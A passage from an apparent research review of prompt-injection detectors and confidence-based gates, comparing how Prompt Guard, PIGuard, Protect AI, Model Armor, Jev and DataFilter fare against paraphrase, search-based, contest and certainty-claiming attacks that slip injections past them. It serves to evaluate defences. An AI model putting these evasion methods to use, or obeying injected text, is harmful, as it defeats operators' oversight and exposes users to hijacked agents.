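A test at a threshold of 0.5 is a better check, because severity could then fall as low as 0.5. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, ran one at eBay with the same two Prompt Guard models and 47,611 texts. The attacks that the larger model missed had a mean score of 0.011, or a severity of 0.989. The smaller model's severity was 0.983. However, most of the attacks also came from BIPIA, and the team seems to have kept the everyday requests that Biswas removed. Some of the confident misses may therefore be everyday requests that should get a low score.

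### Why the usual calibration figure hides them

The standard measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts texts into bins by score. It takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of attacks, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more texts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 texts are attacks, and a detector scores each attack 0.01 and each harmless text 0. Every text falls into the lowest bin, where the average score is 0.00001 and the share of attacks is 0.001. The calibration error is just under 0.001, which looks excellent, even though the detector missed every attack and scored each one 0.99 too low.

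Biswas proves that, in general, *m* attacks with scores near zero among *N* texts can add at most *m*/*N* to the pooled error, so rarer attacks affect it less. Attacks can even lower the error. If the harmless texts in the example also scored 0.01, adding the ten attacks would reduce it from 0.01 to 0.009.

A detector's calibration error can be low overall but high on attacks. The clearest real case is the larger Prompt Guard on injections with harmful content. Its calibration error was 0.062 over all 838 texts, which many people would accept, but 0.907 over the 60 attacks alone.

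A high calibration error on attacks alone means that attacks score low, but it doesn't prove that the scores are miscalibrated. When every text is an attack, the actual share of attacks is 1, so the error is one minus the attacks' average score. A perfectly calibrated detector can still have a large error. If one text in 10,000 is an attack and nothing distinguishes it from the others, the calibrated score for every text is 0.0001, and the error on attacks alone is 0.9999. An operator may still care more about this error than about the pooled error, because calibration is a property of the average text with a given score, and an attacker has no reason to send average texts.

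The 0.907 also means that the indirect injections had an average score of 0.093, so at most 19% of them can have scored 0.5 or more. At the default threshold of 0.5, the larger Prompt Guard would have missed at least 81% of them, compared with 22% in its best result.

### Whether the missed attacks work, and why detectors miss them

A missed injection does no harm if the protected model ignores it. Biswas therefore placed the 210 indirect injections in documents for two small open models to summarise, versions of Qwen2.5 with seven and three billion parameters. About 41% worked on the larger model and 43% on the smaller. Protect AI's detector had missed 64% of the injections that worked on the larger model and 68% of those that worked on the smaller. The larger Prompt Guard had missed 60% and 53%, and the smaller Prompt Guard 97% and 98%. The attacks that the two larger detectors caught worked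 about as often as the ones they missed, so these detectors weren't filtering out the more dangerous attacks.

These success rates are weak evidence about current large models, which resist ordinary injections far better. The prompts contained no defence against injection, and the most reliable attack only made the model put emoji in its summary. Biswas worked alone, used one source of indirect injections, and tested only 30 attacks of each type. The finding that misses come with high confidence is better supported than any particular miss rate in his table.

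To find the cause, Biswas separately varied the instruction's wording (harmful or innocuous) and its position (alone or inside an ordinary document). The larger Prompt Guard gave the innocuous instructions an average score of 0.001 alone and 0.005 in a document, compared with 0.105 and 0.072 for the harmful ones. Biswas concludes that the detectors react to harmful content and hardly at all to the presence of an instruction where none belongs. This is partly a result of Meta's narrow definition of malicious text, which doesn't cover a request to answer in another language.

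The explanation fits Protect AI's detector less well. On their own, the innocuous instructions scored 0.523 and the harmful ones 0.226. Inside a document, the innocuous instructions' score fell to 0.070. Length doesn't explain the drop, because the same instructions scored 0.600 among 600 characters of neutral padding and 0.007 among 600 characters of coherent text. Ordinary documents seem to hide instructions from this detector, which is a serious weakness because it is meant to find them there.

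Biswas also tested an attacker who could read the detector's scores. For each of 91 injections, a language model wrote four paraphrases, and he kept the one the detector scored lowest. The larger Prompt Guard's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, and that of Protect AI's detector rose from 65% to 87%. But the paraphrases were less effective against the protected model. The attack success rate on the smaller Qwen model fell from 38.5% to 15.4% for the paraphrases chosen against Prompt Guard, and to 19.8% for those chosen against Protect AI's detector.

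After paraphrasing, about one injection in six both escaped the detector and worked. Biswas presents paraphrasing as a way to make detectors miss attacks with high confidence, but the unmodified injections had succeeded more often. On the same Qwen model, 23% of the originals had both escaped the larger Prompt Guard and worked. For Protect AI's detector, the figure was 29%. Paraphrasing every injection would probably have hurt an attacker, who would have done better to paraphrase only those the detector caught. More paraphrases or a stronger rewriting model might change this result.

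### A model's own doubt as an alarm

Some developers detect injections by asking a general language model whether a text contains one. These models catch more injections than small classifiers do, but an attacker can address the model in the text it is checking. Biswas used the larger Qwen model this way and gave it about 210 malicious texts, each with an added sentence telling the model that the content was safe. The model then missed 31 attacks it had caught without the sentence and caught 10 it had missed. The same sentence made the larger Prompt Guard and Protect AI's detector each flag about 100 more attacks, because the sentence's wording resembles an injection.

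The same problem arises whenever a program uses a language model to classify text from strangers. The program gives the model a text and a list of permitted answers, then acts on the most probable answer. An injection in the text may change that answer. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's uncertainty reveals such attacks. The probabilities come with every answer without extra computation, and the program doesn't have to know which answer the attacker wants.

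In the running example, the model classifies a sports article as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. It labels the original Sports with a probability of 1.00. When the article ends with a note claiming that editors have classified it as world news, the model labels it World with a probability of 0.80. The drop in confidence looks like a useful warning.

To act on the confidence score, the program needs a threshold below which it raises an alarm. Yao and colleagues used 100 held-out articles to set the threshold so that at most 5% of unaltered articles would trigger the alarm. Most unaltered articles get a probability close to 1, but a few are hard to classify, and the fifth-lowest score among the 100 sets the threshold. On the three systems that the team accessed through a provider's interface, the threshold was about 0.62 to 0.70, so the hijacked answer, at 0.80, raises no alarm.

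An alarm that flags low-confidence articles can rank attacks well and still catch none of them. Suppose that 90 of 100 unaltered articles get a top probability of 1.00, the other 10 are difficult and get 0.60, and every hijacked article gets 0.80. A hijacked article is less confident than a random unaltered one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. But any threshold that catches the hijacked articles also flags the 10 difficult ones, which is a 10% false-alarm rate, so an operator who tolerates only 5% catches no hijacked articles.

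The measured results are similar. Across five families of injected text, low confidence distinguished hijacked answers from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 on four of the five systems, but did barely better than chance on the fifth. With the alarm set as described, the three systems missed 51%, 67% and 70% of the answers that the plain note had hijacked. These percentages are imprecise because the alarm level depends on the few least confident articles, and their 95% intervals together span 21% to 100%.

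The team then added one sentence to the note, claiming that the label was certain and asking for full probability. This raised the share of answers the note changed from 21–60% to 99–100%, and the alarm missed 99–100% of the changed answers. The team did not query the models to write this sentence. Claiming certainty without asking for full probability had already raised the share of changed answers the alarm missed to 67–92%. A computer search over 840 combinations of handwritten phrases, with access to the models' probabilities, did little better than the full sentence because there was almost no room for improvement.

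Even when hijacked answers were more certain, low confidence still distinguished them from unaltered answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79, because their top probability was perhaps 0.98 and most unaltered answers were even closer to 1. On another system, the open model open-bosun, the searched text made hijacked answers more confident than unaltered ones. The AUROC fell to 0.20, so an alarm triggered by low confidence would have flagged ordinary articles before hijacked ones.

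Asking a second model didn't help, because when given the same article it chose the attacker's answer in 99 to 100% of the cases where the first model had. Rephrasing the question for the first model also produced the attacker's answer every time. All these attacks worked on systems whose prompts did not tell the model to disregard instructions in the article, and the experiments on the alarm involved only news topics. They don't show whether a model doing security work would be as easily misled.

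### Why Jev's mistakes looked different

Li and colleagues found that human review would have caught the attacks that got past Jev. Jev is a typed decision model, so the developer writes the questions and permitted answers in advance, and the model returns probabilities without generating text. TypeSafe AI released it in early access in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the page for a conference talk. In an example on that page, Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while ordinary code checks whether the customer is entitled to one. The company says it trained Jev to give calibrated probabilities.

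The researchers sent the same texts to Jev, to five general models acting as judges, and to the classifiers Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. In one screening task, Jev flagged 79 of 100 harmful requests. Jev can also rate a request's severity, meaning how much harm the request might do, and it gives a confidence score for that rating. The researchers assumed an application that sends every verdict with a confidence below 0.7 to a person.

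The most successful attack on this task added a sentence that made the request seem less harmful. Jev's verdict became milder for 19 of the 79 requests, of which 12 dropped from block to review and seven passed. Only one of the 19 had a confidence of at least 0.7, and it went to review. All seven requests that passed had confidence below 0.7, so the application would have sent each of them to a person. The same sentence got 56% of GPT-6 Astra's blocked requests through, compared with 9% of Jev's. Some of these passes may not be mistakes, because the added sentence also narrowed the request to something less dangerous.

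This seems to contradict the other two experiments, but several differences could account for it, including the choice of cases. Li and colleagues counted only requests that Jev had flagged before the attack, which excludes the 21 harmful requests it had passed without one, whereas Biswas's severity covers every miss. A request that a model passes only after an attack is likely to be near the decision boundary, while one that it passes without an attack may be far from it.

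The attacks also had different aims. The sentence that worked on Jev was meant to make the harm seem smaller and made no claim of certainty. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that claiming certainty gets a wrong answer past the gate, and that adding such a claim has no downside for the attacker.

The two gates differ as well. Yao and colleagues limited theirs to 5% false alarms, while Li and colleagues used a fixed confidence of 0.7. For a multiple-choice question with *n* options, Jev calculates confidence from the largest probability $p_{\max}$ as

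$$\frac{n\,p_{\max}-1}{n-1}$$

If the question about the hijacked sports article had four options and the top one had a probability of 0.80, the confidence would be 0.73 and the answer would pass the 0.7 cut-off. With two options, the same probability would give a confidence of 0.60, and the answer would go to review. This is only an illustration, because Jev calculates the confidence of its severity rating differently, but it shows how much the effect of a fixed cut-off depends on the number of options.

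Jev may also be less prone to extreme scores. In Lan and colleagues' test, the attacks it missed at a threshold of 0.5 scored 0.163 on average, compared with 0.011 for those missed by the larger Prompt Guard. Jev still missed 64.9% of the attacks in that test, but in Li and colleagues' test it caught 97% of a set of indirect injections whose harm was plainly stated. The choice of attacks evidently matters at least as much as the choice of detector.

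Seven escapes is a small sample. If a third of all escapes were confident, seven in a row without a confident one would happen about 6% of the time. The result also comes from a single attack on a single task. On phishing emails, attacks that forged earlier safety verdicts overturned up to 29% of Jev's blocks, and Li and colleagues did not check how confident Jev was there. Yao and colleagues cite broader evidence against relying on Jev's confidence from JevAdvBench, a set of attacks on Jev in which the program acted only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. Among questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack, 13.8% of the attacked versions still led to a wrong automatic action.

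### Recalibrating scores and moving thresholds

Recalibrating a detector whose scores are too extreme can reduce its calibration error without catching any more attacks. Lan and colleagues recalibrated by changing the temperature, the same adjustment that Meta's sample code for the first Prompt Guard offers, and chose its value on 2,000 separate examples. For the larger Prompt Guard, the mean score of the missed attacks rose from 0.011 to 0.287 and the calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.57, but the number of attacks missed at a threshold of 0.5 stayed at 39,119.

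Raising the temperature above 1 moves scores toward 0.5 but never across it. A temperature of 5 turns a score of 0.01 into about 0.29, and a temperature of 1,000 turns it into 0.499. Because the ranking stays the same, the operator faces the same tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.29 to catch these attacks flags the same harmless texts as lowering it to 0.01 would have before scaling.

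Moving the threshold changes which texts the detector flags. This helps when the detector ranks attacks above harmless texts but the old threshold is in the wrong place. Biswas's Qwen judge, for example, had an AUROC of 0.91 on the hijacks, but at the threshold from the deepset collection it missed 80% of them while flagging only 0.1% of the harmless documents. A lower threshold would have caught more hijacks with a modest increase in false alarms.

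The small classifiers missed nearly all the hijacks even after Biswas reset their thresholds on the harmless emails and tables themselves, again aiming for 1% false alarms. Protect AI's detector missed 99%, the larger Prompt Guard 96% and the smaller one all of them. Protect AI's detector tended to score the harmless documents higher than the attacks (AUROC 0.42), a problem that no threshold can fix.

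### Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer

Biswas argues that reviewing uncertain cases fails for these detectors because their misses don't look uncertain, but he didn't test this. Lan and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.5 in place of a human reviewer. They sent it the texts on which a detector was least certain, then gradually more certain ones, until the whole system missed no more than 1% of attacks. GPT-5.5 had to review about 92% of all texts with either Prompt Guard model and 93% with Jev, because the attacks that a detector missed confidently were the last to be sent. The average time per text rose from 0.04 seconds for Prompt Guard alone to 3.7 seconds with review.

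The reviewer also handled harmless texts poorly. The team had set the reviewer's threshold to avoid missing attacks, and on the examples used to set it, the reviewer flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts. The combined systems blocked 41 to 46% of harmless texts. Since 88% of the texts in this test were attacks, neither the 92% nor the false-positive rates would carry over directly to ordinary traffic. But the queue would be in the same order, with attacks that scored near zero still at the back.

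*One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) tested seven open models as gates that allow or block an agent's proposed actions. Attacks could often reverse a decision, and across these models the reversed decisions were no less confident than the originals. Six lines of routine server log, irrelevant to the decision, led one model to allow 63% of the forbidden actions under a policy it had otherwise enforced without exception. The original decisions already had low confidence. On the public test sets, the correct blocks by the model misled by the log had a median probability of only 0.57, just above 0.5, so a small change could leave it equally confident in the opposite answer.

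Reviewing the least certain decisions therefore helped little. Yao and colleagues report that, in the same experiments, a gate set to send 5% of ordinary traffic to review reduced the average share of forbidden actions allowed under attack from 60.1% to 56.7%.

An attacker can also try to overload the reviewers with false alarms. Li and colleagues added a sentence to harmless requests saying that the wording might sound alarming but was legitimate. Three of the general models held back 19 to 31% of these requests, up from 9 to 12%, while Jev and the two GPT models showed no clear change. Even without the attack, however, Jev flagged 27% of the harmless requests, compared with 9 to 17% for the general models. The test requests were meant to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms.

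Reviewing low-confidence results can still be worthwhile when a detector gives its mistakes low confidence scores, as Jev did with the requests that got past it. Operators can check whether their own system does this by looking at the scores of attacks it has missed. Reviewing a random sample of passed texts would also find some high-confidence misses, but a 1% sample would find only about one in a hundred of them.

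### Reporting errors on attacks separately

Reporting separate error rates for attacks and harmless texts doesn't stop any attacks, but it helps buyers avoid some bad purchases. Azizi and colleagues say a gate fails open when it allows something it should block, and fails closed when it blocks something it should allow. On a public set of prompt injections, the smaller of their two general language models failed open on only 0.7% of attacks but failed closed on 100% of the harmless texts, because it blocked almost everything. Another model failed closed on just 1.5% of harmless texts but failed open on 77% of attacks. Either could look good in an advertisement that quoted only its lower rate. Their overall accuracy, 50% and 61% respectively, shows that both are poor but not what kind of mistake to expect.

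Reports of severity should also include the miss rate. A detector that misses one attack in 1,000 and gives it a score of 0 has a severity of 1, the same as a detector that gives every attack a score of 0. Reports should include the threshold too, since a very low one forces severity up. For alarms that rely on a model's own confidence, Yao and colleagues recommend stating the detection rate at the false-alarm rate the operator will use, and including attacks that claim certainty.

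An application can make some decisions without a confidence score. Azizi and colleagues tested their gates on six policies, such as a ban on sending data outside the company. When they extracted the relevant facts into fixed fields, a simple rule in ordinary code got every case right. That result was guaranteed because they had computed the correct answers from the same facts, and real documents are messier. But if a policy depends only on the destination address, code can check the address against a list, and text claiming that the transfer is certainly permitted doesn't affect the check.

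## Twelve defences retested by attackers who adapt

Biswas's simulated attacker wrote four paraphrases of each injection, kept the one that the detector scored lowest, and stopped. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested twelve recent defences with attacks that they kept revising to suit each defence. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

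Four of the twelve defences are detectors that classify text: Protect AI's model, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's commercial service Model Armor. The rest include carefully worded prompts, extra training for the protected model, and two systems, Data Sentinel and MELON, that monitor how a model behaves when it processes the suspect text.

### One loop, four ways to run it

All the attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes some texts, scores each by how close it came to the goal, selects the most promising and uses them to update how it writes the next batch. For example, if the goal is to get an assistant to forward some invoices, a text that the detector blocks scores low. A text that gets past the detector scores higher even if the assistant doesn't forward the invoices, so the attacker bases the next batch on it.

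Gradient methods calculate how a change to each token would affect the model's output, which requires access to the model's internals. The best-known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to produce a 20-token string. Gradients work poorly on text because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. The team used GCG against only one defence, a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks, and succeeded 96% of the time.

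In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model with no safety training writes a text, receives the system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The team ran 32 of these sessions for each test case, and a training algorithm adjusted the attacking model to favour whatever had scored well. The attack succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers, a way of training models to resist jailbreaks. The team checked its attacks by hand to exclude high scores that did not reflect a real attack. In one experiment, the attacking model had raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which exploited the tendency of language models to echo repeated text.

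The team attacked the detectors with a search guided by a language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a selection of earlier attempts, with their scores and feedback, and wrote new versions. A second model rated each result from 1 to 10, because a pass or fail would not have distinguished a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The feedback also included the detector's confidence score and verdict. To keep the search from getting stuck on one idea, the program grouped attempts by length and variety and kept the best in each group. The search could make up to 800 queries per test case.

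The fourth method was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed them. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so contestants could raise their score by shortening an attack that already worked. They did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

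### What the search did to the four detectors

The tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles work such as email, calendars, chat and travel plans. Each case combines a task from the user with a harmful task planted in something the agent retrieves. The team ran the search on 80 cases. The success rates below are the share of those cases in which at least one of the 800 queries made the agent carry out the harmful task, whether or not it also finished the user's task.

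The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template, which presents the harmful task as an important message. The median number of queries excludes cases where the search never succeeded.

| Detector | User tasks completed, no attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
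| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard is the clearest example of a misleading static test. Results from the fixed attack alone would suggest that it stops everything, but the search got past it in 71% of cases. The failures of Prompt Guard and Model Armor are less surprising, because they barely reduced the success of the fixed attack either.

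The choice of protected model mattered at least as much as the choice of detector. With GPT-5 Mini and no detector, the fixed attack never worked, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Adding PIGuard reduced that to 49% and Model Armor to 56%, while Prompt Guard left it at 75%. The rate rose to 81% with Protect AI's detector, though the detector probably did not help the attacker. The team excluded some cases for this detector only, because it had mistaken the secret that the attacker wanted for an attack and redacted it. Luck may also have contributed, since the team ran the search once per case and says that results vary a lot between runs.

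Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across the twelve defences, because they tested each one using its developer's own procedure and used different attacks. The four detectors are easier to compare, since the same search was run against all of them on the same benchmark. If the 80 cases are independent, a success rate of 71% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and a rate of 90% has one of about seven. PIGuard's lead over the other three is therefore probably real, while the differences among those three could easily be due to chance.

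PIGuard may lead partly because it flags more text of every kind. The study measured the effect of false alarms by giving the agent AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no attack. With either PIGuard or Protect AI's detector, the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. The attacker also used the most queries against these two detectors. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would still appear robust if they were tuned to a tolerable false-positive rate.

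The share of tasks lost overstates the false-positive rate for a single text, because an agent may read several texts per task and one false alarm can ruin the task. If each task involved five retrieved texts and any false alarm made it fail, a false-positive rate of about 12% per text would produce the drop from 74% to 39%. That rate is still far above the 1% or less that operators usually want. It is particularly disappointing for PIGuard, whose developers designed it to avoid false alarms.

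The team's claim that all four detectors substantially reduce the agent's usefulness is too strong. Prompt Guard, which did little to stop the attacks, lowered Gemini's task completion by only two percentage points, and GPT-5 Mini completed slightly more tasks with it than without it, presumably by chance.

### What the contestants added

The search and the contest overlapped on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. For each one, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. A defence can therefore survive a strong automated attack and still fall to a person. The comparison of success rates favours people, because hundreds of contestants might try a scenario that the search attempted only once. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

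Contestants produced 123 successful injections against the detectors in what the team calls the strictest setting. The detailed results cover only Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector, with one scenario each. Surprisingly, both show a higher success rate with the detector than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a detector and 23.8% with Prompt Guard 2. With the same model's reasoning mode on, 12.8% succeeded without a detector and 32.5% with Protect AI's.

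These rates probably depend more on the contestants than on the detectors. Someone who has found a working attack will submit many shorter versions of it to gain points, and each one counts as a success. A challenge that attracted a few persistent experts could therefore have a higher rate than an easier challenge full of beginners. The useful result is that people got past the detectors without seeing their scores or knowing they were there.

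### Injections that read like office routine

Many of the successful texts presented the harmful action as a routine step, for example in a note from a meeting's organiser or a company rule about keeping records. These texts contained no threats, strange characters or orders to ignore anything. The search also tried encodings, other languages and different file formats, but the team noticed no completely new strategy.

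Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector without context cannot flag such texts without also flagging many harmless ones, such as genuine notes about new procedures. The detectors with the best results already blocked a lot of legitimate work.

One response is to give the defence more context. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model to rewrite retrieved text instead of scoring it. DataFilter receives the user's request and the text, deletes any instructions that don't belong, and passes the rest to the protected model. If the user asks for a summary of a job application, for example, DataFilter should delete a sentence telling the model to recommend the applicant but keep the employment history.

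DataFilter needs to receive the user's request along with the data it filters. An early version without the request stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting everything that looked like an instruction, including harmless items on to-do lists. With the request, DataFilter kept the success rate of four standard attacks on AgentDojo to 1.2% or less. The agent, which used GPT-4o, still completed 79% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 81% without the filter.

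Wang and colleagues also tried to break their own defence. They wrote attacks addressed to the filter, some meant to pass off the injected instruction as the clean text. These succeeded in 0% of cases on AgentDojo and at most 1% on another benchmark. The search method from the twelve-defence study then succeeded in 83%. Some of the successful texts were worded as a necessary step in the user's task, like the attacks on the detectors.

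The handwritten attacks and the search both count as adaptive, but only the handwritten attacks would have led a buyer to trust DataFilter. The developers had imagined an attacker who argues with the filter, whereas the search found texts that did not trigger it. The search still succeeded less often against DataFilter (83%) than against Prompt Guard (94%), and DataFilter had almost no effect on the agent's normal work. Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search attacks for Nasr's team, supplied these results, so they extend the original experiment to another defence but are not an independent check of it.

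### What extra layers buy

Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but attackers have good reason to look for texts that both miss. If an application blocks a text whenever any detector flags it, attackers can keep revising the text to lower whichever detector's score is highest. A note that reads like ordinary office mail may well score low on every detector, particularly if the detectors were trained on similar collections of attacks.

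False alarms also accumulate when detectors are combined. Two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless texts will together flag up to 2%. On AgentDojo, an agent that completes 39% of its tasks with one detector would probably complete fewer with two.

Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails, but they give no figures for stacks of detectors. Their closest results pair a detector with a model that was itself trained to resist injections. That model, MetaSecAlign, is Meta's Llama 3.3 with this training added, so its results show what the training adds to each detector. Each cell below gives the success rate of the search, then the median number of queries it needed.

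| Detector | Ordinary Llama 3.3 | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 14 | 96% / 37 |
| Protect AI | 94% / 22 | 94% / 61 |
| Prompt Guard | 99% / 22 | 95% / 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 82% / 22 | 82% / 70 |
| PIGuard | 61% / 45 | 64% / 93 |

The training hardly changed how often the search succeeded, but the search needed two to three times as many queries. The median rose from 14 queries with no protection to 93 with both the training and PIGuard. A second layer seems to slow attackers down without stopping many of them. The delay has some value if the operator notices the failed attempts and acts on them, but none if the attacker is practising on a private copy.

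### Hiding the score

The search received each detector's confidence score, so an obvious countermeasure is to keep that score secret. Suppose an attacker must get five features of a text right, each with eight possible wordings, and each correct choice lowers the score a little. An attacker who sees the score can settle the features one at a time in at most 40 tries, while one who sees only a verdict that changes when all five are right may have to try up to 8⁵, or 32,768, combinations.

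Attackers have an easier task with real language, because many different texts will get past the detector and a language model can make educated guesses about what they look like. Attackers may also learn from other signs, such as the assistant's reply. If the assistant answers the user's question but ignores the planted request, the text got past the detector and the attacker needs to make it more persuasive.

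Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) used *PIArena*, a platform for running many attacks and defences on the same tasks, to test an attacker who receives no scores. The adaptive attack first rewrites an injection using ten strategies, such as presenting it as an author's note. If none of the rewrites works, the attacking model revises them using only the system's response. It makes a rewrite subtler if the defence caught it, and more forceful if the protected model ignored it.

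Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, was both the attacker and the model being protected. The harmful tasks included adding phishing links or advertisements to answers and falsely telling users that their subscription had expired. A language model judged whether each attack had worked. The table gives averages over 13 sets of tasks, mostly answering questions and summarising documents. The direct attack is just the harmful request. The combined attack is a fixed template that includes an order to ignore earlier instructions.

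| Defence | Quality of answers, no attack | Combined attack | Direct attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.66 | 25% | 30% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 0.72 | 22% | 27% | 79% |
| DataFilter | 0.63 | 22% | 37% | 58% |

An attacker without scores thus did about as well against Prompt Guard and PIGuard as the search did with scores. These results show that hiding the score is not enough to make these detectors safe, and the contest suggests the same. They don't prove that scores are useless to attackers, because the two experiments differ in their tasks, protected models and methods of attack. Testing that would require running the same attack on the same detector with and without the score.

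Operators also can't keep the scores secret for some products, because anyone can download Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard and read the scores on their own computer. An operator can still hide the threshold, but an attacker who gets the score down to almost zero doesn't need to know it. Only Model Armor's scores could stay secret, because Google runs it as a service, and its customers would still have to avoid revealing them through their own applications.

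PIGuard's false alarms nearly halved the number of completed tasks on AgentDojo, but reduced the quality of ordinary answers by only two points in PIArena. PIGuard may have more trouble with the output of office tools, which often contains harmless instructions, than with encyclopaedia articles. An operator would have to test it on the kind of text their own application handles.

Geng and colleagues planted innocent-looking text containing false facts in documents that the model used to answer questions. The model gave the attacker's answer in 81% of cases both without a detector and with PIGuard. Prompt Guard reduced this to 74%, but also flagged some harmless documents. Strictly speaking, this is misinformation rather than prompt injection, since the text need not contain an instruction. A detector that looks for instructions may therefore have none to detect, and recognising the falsehood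 would require knowing the correct answer.

### How much effort is realistic

Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not consider how much effort an attack takes, though an operator might object that few real attackers have the resources of a leading AI company. They accept that some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computing power than anyone has, as in cryptography. But they don't consider a defence secure in this sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

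Their own results weaken the objection further, because the search did not need a vast budget. When it beat a detector on Gemini, it typically needed between 21 and 46 queries, and it usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200. The attack in PIArena did not need a vast budget either, as its attacking model was tiny by current standards.

The attacker's access was more generous than the budget, because the search could try repeatedly on the same case, with the user's request held constant, and observe the result each time. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger's assistant usually doesn't know what the user will ask, which other documents the assistant will read or whether the email had any effect. Wang and colleagues call the attacker's knowledge in the search unrealistic but useful as a worst case, which seems fair.

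The number of tries greatly affects how often an attack succeeds. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model can respond to earlier refusals. The model's first attempt succeeded 0 to 1% of the time. The defenders were language models without a separate detector, so this rate doesn't apply directly to detectors, but it suggests that an attacker with a single blind attempt is a much smaller threat than the one in the twelve-defence study.

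However, an attacker who has practised on a copy of the detector may need only one attempt against the real target. For the dispute over budgets, the cost of computing matters less than how well these attacks transfer to a slightly different application. Operators can also make practice harder by choosing a private detector.

Another argument for detectors is that they still stop careless or unskilled attackers. Nasr and colleagues agree, and consider detectors a useful but limited part of a larger defence. PIGuard's results support this argument, because it completely stopped the fixed attack on Gemini. In PIArena, PIGuard and Prompt Guard each cut the success of the combined attack by about two thirds.

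Prompt Guard's success against careless attackers depends heavily on how they word their requests. Wang and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 on InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides harmful requests in the results of simulated tools. Without a detector, plain requests succeeded against GPT-4o in 34.4% of cases, and the same requests introduced by an order to ignore all previous instructions succeeded in 38.6%. Prompt Guard 2 reduced the success rate to 0.1% for requests with that order, but only to 33.8% for plain requests. This difference is to be expected, because Meta trained the detector to look only for explicit overrides.

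### Other tests, and the versions they used

Several groups had reached similar conclusions before October 2025. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) broke all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%. A month later, in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argued that developers had tested their defences with too few kinds of attack and relied on misleading measures.

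Jia and colleagues ran the first version of Prompt Guard on two sets of language tasks. It caught every attack but also flagged 89% of the harmless texts in one set and 84% in the other. These rates are far above the 2.9% that Jacob and colleagues measured on different texts, perhaps because Jia's team also counted the model's broad "injection" label.

They did not attack Prompt Guard adaptively, perhaps because a detector that flags nearly everything isn't worth the trouble. Their adaptive attack was against Attention Tracker, which examines the protected model's internal activity. The method is useful for thinking about any detector, because it writes down the attacker's two aims as a single quantity to minimise. In simplified form, it is

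$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{evade}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{task}}$$

The first term falls as the detector rates the text more harmless, and the second falls as the protected model becomes more likely to give the answer the attacker wants. The constant $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. If evading the detector made an injection much less effective, as it did in Biswas's paraphrasing experiment, no text would make both terms small.

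The researchers tested Attention Tracker by using GCG to change the words that introduce the injection. The detector then missed 66% of attacks on one set of tasks and 100% on the other. Every text that escaped detection also made the protected model give the attacker's answer. One set had only 50 cases and the other 25, and the protected model had only 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker also needed full access to that model.

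PIArena is the best independent support for the results on text detectors. Its team shares no members with Nasr's, although Jinyuan Jia worked on both PIArena and the critical evaluation. PIArena used a different attack, weaker feedback and different tasks, but its attack still got past Prompt Guard and PIGuard most of the time. The success rates would presumably have been lower if the detectors had been protecting a stronger model. When Geng and colleagues tried the direct attack on ten models with one set of questions and no detector, it succeeded in 31% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 61 to 92% on the others.

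The versions matter because Meta changed Prompt Guard so much between releases. The contest and Wang and colleagues both used the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. Nasr's team presumably used it in their search too, since they cite the 2025 paper on Meta's newer tools. Geng and colleagues cite Meta's documentation from 2024, before Prompt Guard 2 came out, but their detector reduced the quality of ordinary answers only from 0.74 to 0.66. That is hard to reconcile with the false alarms that Jia's team found in the first version, so Geng's team may have used the second.

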